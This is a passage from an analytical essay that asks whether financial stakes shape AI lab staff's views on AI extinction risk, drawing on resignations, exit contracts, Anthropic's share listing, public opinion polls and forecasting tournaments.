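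Three years earlier, in May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They gave up little by signing, because all three rivals signed together and none promised to do anything. The statement still counts against the view that people with billions at stake cannot see the danger.

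### A resignation two months before vesting

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", as Stanciuc reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

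Coxon left after four months, Mills reports in *Scoop* (2026), and Anthropic's staff must stay for six before any of their shares vest. He would have reached six months in early November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market. As an invented example, if the company had promised him $4 million in shares over four years, with the first eighth vesting at six months, he would have given up the full $4 million by leaving, including $500,000 that he would have received two months later.

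He still owns shares in OpenAI. A warning that damaged only Anthropic might have raised their value, but he criticised both companies and called for an industry-wide slowdown that would lower it. More than 115 million people or accounts had viewed his post by the next day. That attention can be worth money, though perhaps less to someone who says he is leaving the field.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but expected it to do so later, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, adds that he had moved from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. He can therefore report first-hand what his colleagues believe, but his forecast of a disaster is as open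 to dispute as an outsider's.

He wrote that those colleagues, the people who build AI, earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints his post in Turkish, including a distinction between the two companies that most summaries leave out. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not taken the danger to heart, while people at Anthropic understand it but are racing to get there first because they think nobody else will be responsible. His description of OpenAI matches the guess by the OpenAI employee on LessWrong that most colleagues did not regard extinction as a serious possibility.

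Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI pursue the aims its developers intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. CNN misreported his estimate as under 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a later post he pointed out that Anthropic, in its own risk report, judges present models unlikely to gain such power, so his estimate concerns future systems.

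Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he wrote this. He was probably not risking his job, because Amodei has given estimates of up to 25%. But Hubinger was telling customers and investors, weeks before a share sale, that the company had no solution to the problem he was hired to work on. Compared with AI Impacts' survey results, his estimate is also higher than it first looks, because it covers only extinction, and only within the next ten years.

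Others voiced concern without giving a number. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried "AI will kill us all". A New York Times report carried by the Irish Times also quotes private messages among Anthropic staff. One employee wrote that Coxon had said what they had all been saying, and that it was "just public-facing now".

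These messages are some of the best evidence that staff were afraid but kept quiet. They suggest that Coxon's departure changed who heard about these fears without changing how many people had them. Staff had been meeting in encrypted chats and at private dinners, which they probably wouldn't have done if they thought open discussion was safe. Connor Leahy of ControlAI told the newspaper that people had kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist or extreme. If so, they were protecting their reputations at least as much as their shares. However, Leahy campaigns for AI regulation and benefits if people believe that many insiders secretly agree with him.

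Coxon's own belief does not fit Sinclair's remark, because his worry grew while he was drawing his salary and coming closer each week to owning his shares. He described his change of heart as gradual and emotional until "eventually it kind of snapped".

### Contracts that paid for silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and departing staff who refused to sign it risked losing shares that had already vested.

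Employees who leave a company normally lose their unvested shares but keep their vested ones, whatever they say afterwards. Under an agreement like OpenAI's, an engineer who left with $1 million in vested shares would keep them only if she stayed quiet. The agreement also barred her from revealing that it existed. When a former employee from those years said nothing about safety, outsiders could not tell whether he was unworried or had signed the agreement.

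Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, expecting to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The next month, after the agreements became public, Altman apologised and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. It also released most former staff from their promises not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo could not have counted on this when he refused, so his decision is strong evidence that he meant what he said. In interviews that year he put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%.

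In June 2024 he and twelve others published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Robins-Early reports in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks* that eleven of the thirteen were current or former staff of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism. The Hill reports that six of the thirteen withheld their names.

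Two years later, 24% of the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" were anonymous, down from 46% of the 13 earlier signers. The earlier group was too small for the difference to mean much, and the later signers had their employers' approval and asked for something milder. But other signs suggest that staff now risk less by speaking. By September 2026, people still working at three companies were describing their fears under their own names. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, and urged those who remain at the companies to think about how to use their leverage.

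Informal pressures remain. Before he joined Anthropic in late 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith negotiated what he could publish. He explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he needs approval only for writing about his work there, and can otherwise write freely as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He still expected some friction from social pressure, confidential information and being busy. He also showed that post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it.

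### People whose stake changed

Most staff who speak out have held the same kind of job for years, so nobody can compare their views with and without a stake in the industry. A few well-known people make such a comparison possible. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. They have similar training and seniority but have had different employers and later careers.

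| | Change in stake | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | Alarmed shortly before he left, and afterwards |
| Bengio | Remained a professor | Became alarmed in 2023 |
| LeCun | Left Meta around the end of 2025 and founded an AI company | Dismissive before and after |
| Carlsmith | Left a grant-making foundation for Anthropic in 2025 | Alarmed before he joined, and signed the July letter afterwards |

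Hinton grew alarmed about AI while he still worked at Google, and said he left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected the company. Time reports that he signed the 2023 statement on extinction within weeks of resigning. By his own account, working at Google limited what he said more than what he believed. But he was 75 and already wealthy, so he had much less to lose than a young engineer with a mortgage and unvested shares.

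LeCun remained sceptical of AI danger after he left Meta, which counts against the idea that his Meta salary caused his scepticism. But he still has a stake in AI. His new company pursues an alternative to large language models, which he considers a dead end. If he is right, people have less reason to fear those models and more reason to invest in his company. He held this view of language models before he had the company, so the company cannot be its original source, but he now has a new reason to keep it.

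Bengio's stake hardly changed when his belief did, and he had no salary from a frontier AI company to protect during the years when he avoided the conclusion. If his attachment to his work held him back, as he says, then wanting to think well of one's career can keep a person from understanding something, as Sinclair said a salary can. A person can also overcome that obstacle without changing jobs.

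Carlsmith moved in the opposite direction, and he described the possible bias before it could affect him. He wrote that a salary or shares might make him less willing to push for things that would harm the company commercially. He also thought he might absorb the opinions of like-minded colleagues. To limit these effects, he planned to keep talking to people who disagree and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave even if Anthropic's shares lost their value. He has since said that he will accept the shares for now, partly because of how much he could donate, and may give them up later.

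Carlsmith published long arguments about AI danger before he joined Anthropic, so anyone can compare them with what he writes there. But he refused to promise that his views would never move towards his colleagues', because he might learn something from them. If his estimate of the danger falls, readers will not know whether the evidence or the company shares changed his mind. His old job also gave him a stake in the subject, since part of it was to investigate AI risk for a foundation that funds work on it.

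He also said he was substantially more worried about AI systems with the wrong aims than the typical Anthropic leader or staff member. His account is some evidence against the view that everyone there privately expects doom, and is worth considering alongside the messages in the group chat.

### Granting the danger and defending the job

Interviews with frontier researchers give many examples of justification. Jasmine Sun, the writer whom Qureshi interviewed, asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all had no idea, and many expected few jobs to be left. Some kept building AI because they hoped to secure their own future before it creates a "permanent underclass" of people with no valuable skills. For these researchers, believing in the harm is a reason to keep the salary, which is the opposite of what Sinclair described. However, they were talking about unemployment,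 and few people would save money to protect themselves from extinction.

Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* explains how people who fear extinction defend their work on AI. An AI system powerful enough to end humanity might also be powerful enough to save it. If someone is going to build it regardless, careful people may have a duty to build it first. Many researchers expect the first superintelligence to shut down every competing project, so coming second would achieve nothing. Someone who accepts these arguments can come to believe AI is more dangerous and conclude that she should work longer hours.

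Goedecke finds the extinction scenario too silly to believe, but insists that those who believe it are sincere. Yudkowsky was publishing such warnings by 2008, long before frontier AI companies had shares to sell. This is a good reply to the charge that the fear was recently invented as marketing. It is weaker evidence that an engineer who joined in 2025, and learned to talk about AI danger at work, is sincere.

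The danger can even be a reason to take the job. When Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined OpenAI in September 2026, he cited a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Carlsmith gave a similar reason. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a frontier company can share evidence of danger and support regulation in ways that outsiders cannot. He is less sure of this than he would like to be, but he would work there even if he thought the company did more harm than good, as long as his own work was helpful.

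Coxon knew these arguments and rejected them. He wrote that accepting the race as inevitable is an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's chat channels, and that it requires extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. He and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger and Anthropic's good intentions, but only Hubinger thinks this justifies staying.

People who stay at AI companies only because of the race should favour a binding halt. The 546 Anthropic employees who signed the July letter passed a weak version of this test by asking for the tools to slow down, though not for a slowdown. Their chief executive, Dario Amodei, went a little further in September when he called on companies to slow the improvement of their models, but the limits he proposed depend on the whole industry taking part (Umoh, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, 2026). A sincere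 person trapped in a race would propose this, but so would someone who wanted to sound responsible while changing nothing. The two will act differently once a government drafts a specific limit and company staff have to support or oppose it.

### Insiders who reject the danger

Many people with stakes in AI dismiss the danger. In 2015, Andrew Ng, who then ran AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called talk of doomsday "pretty irresponsible" in 2017. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said in 2023 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "preposterously ridiculous".

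None of them lost anything by saying so, and their employers had good reason to be pleased. The statements may still be sincere. An executive who had examined the argument and found it weak would say the same thing as one who had been afraid to examine it, so readers can't tell the two apart from their statements alone. The same is true of an executive's warning when his investors do not mind it.

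Status may matter as much as money. According to Sun, "doomer" is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, where people use it for a timid pessimist who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. She thinks this steers impressionable young people away from safety work, though technical safety research suffers less because figures such as Hinton support it. An engineer could therefore dismiss the danger to keep her friends' respect, even if doing so had no effect on her pay.

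Sun also met influential people who do not mind if humans lose control. One told her he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things. She does not think this view is common inside the companies. Someone who holds it may accept every factual step in the argument that AI is dangerous and object only to the word "danger". In a survey like AI Impacts', they could sincerely rate the disempowerment of humanity as extremely good.

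### Why volunteers and leavers mislead

People who sign letters or resign in public are not a random sample of company staff. Neither are those who have recorded video testimonies for Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, because they had already decided that speaking was worth the trouble. Such testimonies show that some insiders hold these beliefs, but not how many.

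Resignations exaggerate worry in a way that simple arithmetic can show. Take a company of 1,000 people in which 300 are worried about extinction. Suppose that in one year 20% of the worried leave and 5% of the others do:

| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Leave | 60 | 35 | 63% |
| Stay | 240 | 665 | 27% |

Journalists who interviewed the 95 leavers would conclude that most of the company was frightened. A survey of those who stayed would show less worry than one taken before the departures, though nobody had changed their mind. The distortion is worse in practice because worried leavers may post public warnings, while calm ones start new jobs without comment.

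Former staff may also describe their past in a flattering way. Umoh writes that the longer someone works on a technology he later calls dangerous, the harder it is to separate principled dissent from a wish for absolution. Coxon is less open to this suspicion than most over his work at Anthropic, but he spent most of his three years at OpenAI. Those who left earlier had often worked for many years, and had presumably collected their shares, before they spoke. They gave up less by leaving than Coxon did, but if they still own those shares, they would lose more money from a successful warning.

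### The shares go on sale

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026, and 93 of the document's 335 pages describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and a company that leaves one out may face lawsuits, so including the warning was safer than omitting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus closely and found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot". He concluded that Anthropic wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

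Investors were not put off, and the company raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing. The shares went on sale at $83 on 19 November and closed at $97.17 that day, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would not bend to "business or political pressure". Shareholders can now see hour by hour how any delay affects the share price, which will make that promise harder to keep.

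*‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, while protesters outside called for a freeze on AI. An employee with $4 million in vested shares could take out $400,000 and keep $3.6 million in the company. For most people, $400,000 is enough to make resigning much less frightening. But the remaining shares are now easier to value, so the employee can also see more clearly what a slowdown might cost them.

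The listing makes possible a better comparison than any of these individual cases. The company and its banks set the date on which staff could first sell, so employees' fears did not determine when their own shares became saleable. Researchers could ask Anthropic's staff for anonymous estimates of the danger now, then ask again once they can sell most of their holdings. They would need answers from everyone, not only from those who sell, because worried people may sell first. Staff at OpenAI, which in September was still planning its own listing, could serve as a comparison group. If estimates rose at Anthropic and not at OpenAI, that would suggest that holding shares they couldn't sell had made Anthropic's staff believe less in the danger. If the anonymous estimates stayed the same but more people began to warn under their own names, the shares had probably kept them from voicing concerns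 they already had.

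## How widely people without a stake accept the danger

Most people have never owned shares in an AI company or earned a living by building AI. If dependence on the industry is what stops people from accepting the danger argument, most of the public should accept it readily. Polls find wide agreement on some questions about the danger and much less on others. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The results were published by the AI Policy Institute (2023), a think tank that campaigns for rules on AI.

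### Agreement, probability, worry and policy

Pollsters usually ask whether preventing extinction should be a priority, how likely extinction is, which dangers come to mind unprompted, or whether to limit AI development. Americans have answered all four kinds of question.

A month before the YouGov poll, the research group Rethink Priorities showed the same statement to American adults. The group's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities has also asked Americans how likely AI is to cause extinction by 2100, and the median answer was about 15%, according to its later British study. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, instead asked people to name the most likely causes of extinction in their own words. The Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* gives the voters' answers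 on policy from July 2023.

| What pollsters asked Americans | Result |
|---|---|
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | 59% of adults and 70% of voters agreed |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction by 2100? | Median of about 15% |
| What are the likeliest causes of extinction? (own words) | About 7% mentioned AI |
| Should AI development slow down or speed up? | 72% said slow down, 8% said speed up |

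People can agree with the statement even if they think extinction is very unlikely. An airline passenger may want the airline to prioritize preventing crashes and still expect to land safely.

The median of 15% is closer to what the danger argument requires, but respondents were split, and their most common answer was about 1%. For example, if ten people answered 1%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 50% and 80%, the median would be 15% even though the most common answer was 1%. The figure also depends heavily on how the question is asked, as Karger and colleagues found.

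In the most careful attempt to find out how many people think of AI without a prompt, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to list the three things most likely to wipe out humanity within a century. About 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear or similar weapons, 37% for pandemics and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. When YouGov offered a list of threats in 2023, about 17% picked AI. YouGov's respondents chose about two threats on average, while nearly everyone in the Rethink Priorities study named three, so YouGov's figures should have been lower. Its figure for climate change was lower, but its figure for AI was higher. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find extinction from AI plausible only once somebody raises it, or may think of it but fear looking silly.

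Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents expected extinction and left AI off their list, so only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI as a top issue. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. The other 4% who ranked AI as a top issue must have done so for some reason other than expecting extinction.

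### American polls since 2025

The share of Americans who seem to expect a catastrophe varies widely with the question. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That is twice the share Jain reports from the following summer. The wording, the answer options and the choice of adults or voters probably explain much of the difference, since fear is unlikely to have halved during eight months of increasingly alarming news.

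In mid-September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, the firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* repeats the headline figure, that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks that figure into 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk, and 26% who saw a moderate one, though someone who puts the chance at 3% might well call that moderate.

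Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a later poll in which 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though only 38% were very concerned. In another, conducted in October by Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%) and of it eliminating many jobs (65%).

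YouGov had asked a broader question early in 2026, about whether any technology would end the human race.

| Date | Sample | Answer counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| February–March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% | YouGov |
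| May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | AI is likely to cause extinction | 27% | Jain |
| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | Blaze Media |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | High risk of extinction from AI | 33% | The Pulse of NH |

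The differences between the rows do not show a trend, because no two polls asked the same question. YouGov, however, has repeated one question over several years. In an early poll of 20,810 adults, 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. MarketingProfs reports that the figure was 36% in a sample of 1,110 by the end of 2024. YouGov found that it rose again after March 2025. The argument that AI is dangerous hardly changed in that time, so people were probably reacting to the news.

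In the 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, well above the average. Some may have rated their knowledge highly because they had read many alarming articles. Still, the result does not fit the idea that only people who know little about AI fear it.

In YouGov's poll from early 2026, 43% of people who had ever worked in technology were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. They were also more likely to say that they were not concerned (51% against 45%), because fewer of them were undecided. If a technology career made people dismiss the danger, the concerned share should have been lower. But that group could include a retired telephone-support worker as well as an engineer with shares in OpenAI, and the question was not about AI alone. The poll is therefore evidence against a broad cultural divide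 between technology workers and everyone else, but hardly any evidence against an effect of large shareholdings.

### Why support for limits is a poor guide

Large majorities of Americans want to restrain AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In another 2026 poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

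Support for limiting AI development falls as the proposed limits get stricter. Public First found 48% in favour of pausing the development of more advanced AI and 31% in favour of continuing. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a middle option, 47% chose it, while 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

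A person can support any of these limits without accepting the danger argument. Someone who wants a slowdown to save her job, for example, may not have thought about superintelligence. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

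People who give AI low priority may still believe it is dangerous. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press, brought up *The Terminator*, the film in which machines try to exterminate humanity, and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Bénabou's model predicts this attitude among people who cannot escape a danger or do much about it. Voters may also leave AI off their list of top issues because neither party offers a policy they think would help. In the October poll, 49% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI.

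But many of the worried answers are probably shallow. If 17% of adults, or about 45 million Americans, really thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, we would expect far more of them to be changing their plans or their votes. Jain, who directs political data at the magazine that ran the summer poll, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

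### Other countries

General enthusiasm for AI is a poor predictor of whether people accept the extinction statement. South Koreans are unusually positive about AI. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with half of Americans. Yet in an international survey published by the UK government, agreement with the statement was highest in South Korea, at 56%, and lowest in Germany, at 40%. In nearly every country in that survey, more than half of respondents worried about humans losing control of AI.

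South Koreans may like today's AI because they think it is powerful, and fear future AI for the same reason. They may also be more willing to agree with a statement about global priorities. In either case, people in a country that isn't hostile to AI can still endorse the warning.

In Britain, 48% agreed with the statement and 12% disagreed, according to Public First, so around four in ten took no side. Public First also found that 65% thought AI much smarter than humans was possible. In November 2026, pollsters asked 1,800 Russian adults whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified. 18% called them definitely justified, 41% rather justified and 31% exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). The question did not mention extinction, and a person might fear losing control of AI without fearing extinction.

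### Why people without a stake disagree

Rethink Priorities followed up its poll by asking a new sample of Americans to explain their answers. This time 31% disagreed with the statement, and the researchers sorted their comments by theme. A comment could belong to more than one theme.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
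| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

About 7% of the sample rejected the idea of extinction (23.4% of the 31% who disagreed). Many others who disagreed objected to the comparison with nuclear war, or thought climate change would do damage sooner. Some of them might therefore support action on AI, and Rethink Priorities warns campaigners that comparing AI with other threats could provoke a backlash. The 7% is a lower limit on disbelief because the researchers did not sort the comments of people who agreed, some of whom may have thought extinction very unlikely.

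People who thought AI was not yet a threat often thought that settled the question. One person could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. Another recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. They wrote in 2023, and anyone who judged the danger by the systems of that time has since had good reason to reconsider. Others believed that a computer can do only what people program it to do, which is not true of systems that developers train.

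Engineers at AI companies give some of the same reasons, in more technical language. People with no stake in the industry also conclude that dangerous systems are decades away, or that developers will keep control, so an engineer's reasons alone are not evidence that her pay influenced her, though she may be protecting her salary.

### What people think after hearing the argument

Most people who answer polls have never heard the full argument that AI is dangerous. To test the claim properly, researchers need to explain the argument to people without a stake and see whether it persuades them.

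*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, attendees anonymously estimated the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

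About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the median exaggerates the change because people chose between broad ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. If nobody else changed their mind, the average shift across the whole audience was about 3 percentage points.

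The shift depended on how much people already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers are the most relevant people here, and 12 points is a substantial rise for an hour's discussion. But there were only 15 of them, and they had all chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 already thought reducing the risk should be a global priority. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. The drop among experts comes from two people.

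Soares also had an interest in the result because he co-wrote both the study and the book. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience members chose to attend and may have felt pressure to report more worry. Nobody asked the audience again weeks later, and no comparison group heard a talk by a sceptic.

For AI Impacts, Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote up ten arguments that AI is risky, and in 2024 they tested the arguments on about 570 members of the American public. The report, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, calls the exercise "small and scrappy". The first results were so confusing that Grace and Young ran four versions.

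When participants read an argument about AI risk together with counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimate of the danger than raised it. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3%, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary that may have missed details. The same summary adds that people's estimates, and how much they changed them, varied depending on whether they used a text box, a slider or buttons. If the answer format also affects the results, a rise as small as 1.3% is weak evidence that the arguments persuaded people.

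The Harvard audience also heard objections but became more worried. One likely reason, besides the choice of audience, is that Soares could reply to Kestin, while nobody answered the objections that AI Impacts' participants read. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested following each counterargument with a response, and wondered whether that would just reverse the result again. If it did, the trial's result would mostly have depended on which side participants read last.

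A better trial would randomly assign people to read the argument alone, the argument with objections, or the argument with objections and replies, and question them again a month later. If individual changes vary by about 10 points, researchers would need more than 900 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 1.3 points.

In his June 2025 post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urged people who fear AI to say so plainly, because officials and public figures had been more receptive than his colleagues expected. He described a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests raised only mild concerns, such as AI helping Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that the process could start within three years. Soares also cited endorsements of his forthcoming book, including one from Ben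 Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve.

These reports show that some influential people without an obvious stake take the danger seriously, and that some of them say so only in private. The reports are weak evidence of how common such people are, because officials who accept a dinner invitation from Soares are probably curious about AI already, and publishers do not print the replies of people who disliked a book. Some people also endorsed the book without fully agreeing with it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, recommended taking its proposals seriously but said he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction. Soares's report is anecdotal, and he would like it to be typical. Readers could judge how receptive officials are if he published a count of everyone he had approached and how each had responded.

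### Forecasters who heard the argument and were not persuaded

Superforecasters are some of the best evidence against the claim that people without a stake widely accept the danger. Most have no income from AI, and they discussed the danger at length in the 2022 tournament run by Karger and colleagues, yet their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was only 0.38%. The American public's median was about 40 times higher, although most of the public has no AI income either.

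The tournament's 169 participants spent months making forecasts, first alone and then in teams with specialists. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy. The superforecasters and the specialists still disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who strongly disagreed about AI and asked them to work out why they disagreed. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, and the concerned participants were all specialists. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a category that includes some disasters short of extinction.

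| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The project persuaded almost nobody in either direction, and many participants who changed their estimates did not credit the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who became less worried, three said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

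The sceptics had no AI salary to protect, and they had weeks to study the argument with people who believed it. If having no financial stake were enough to make people accept the danger, far more of them should have changed their minds. Their continued doubt also makes it more plausible that some engineers at AI companies dismiss the danger for honest reasons.

The sceptics may still be wrong. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinction. They also start from how often similar things have happened before, which usually works well but may fail for a new technology. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so in July 2025. The specialists gave 8.6%, which was better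 but also far too low. According to Kestin and Soares, other forecasters in 2021 expected this to happen more than a decade later than it did.

Superforecasters also have a reputation to protect. A forecaster who predicts extinction looks foolish if it doesn't happen and gets no credit if it does, because nobody survives to give it. This is a weaker motive than millions of dollars in shares, but it also favours low estimates. Some of the concerned specialists had the opposite incentive because they work on the dangers of AI for a living.

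### Interests outside the AI industry

People without an AI salary can still gain or lose from AI. Theusch's main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. Someone in his position has a reason to think badly of AI whether or not it could cause extinction, and the CBS News poll found that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more pessimistic about AI overall. They may be right about both dangers, or fear for their income may have made them more pessimistic about AI's other effects.

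Comparing age groups is a rough test of whether people fear AI mainly because of their careers. If they do, the young should be more worried than the retired. In the Associated Press poll, Americans under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 or over. In Russia the pattern was reversed, with 49% of people aged 18 to 29 calling fears of losing control of AI justified, compared with 68% of those over 60. Career worries may matter in America, but they cannot explain the Russian result.

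Pensions give people a reason to want AI companies to succeed. Suppose a teacher has $200,000 in a fund that tracks the stock market, with a third of it in companies whose value depends on AI. If a halt to frontier AI cut those shares by 30%, she would lose $20,000. Far smaller holdings changed how people voted in Jha and Shayo's experiment, so a loss of that size might matter. But their participants had to attend to their assets every week, and the teacher may never have looked at what her fund holds. A poll could test whether pensions affect support for a halt by first asking people whether they think their pension depends on AI, then asking whether they support a halt.

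Many people also find AI useful. In the October 2026 poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. In an October 2025 YouGov poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots said they found them at least somewhat helpful. Someone who relies on a chatbot at work would lose a little if the government restricted AI, though most proposals for a halt would leave existing systems running.

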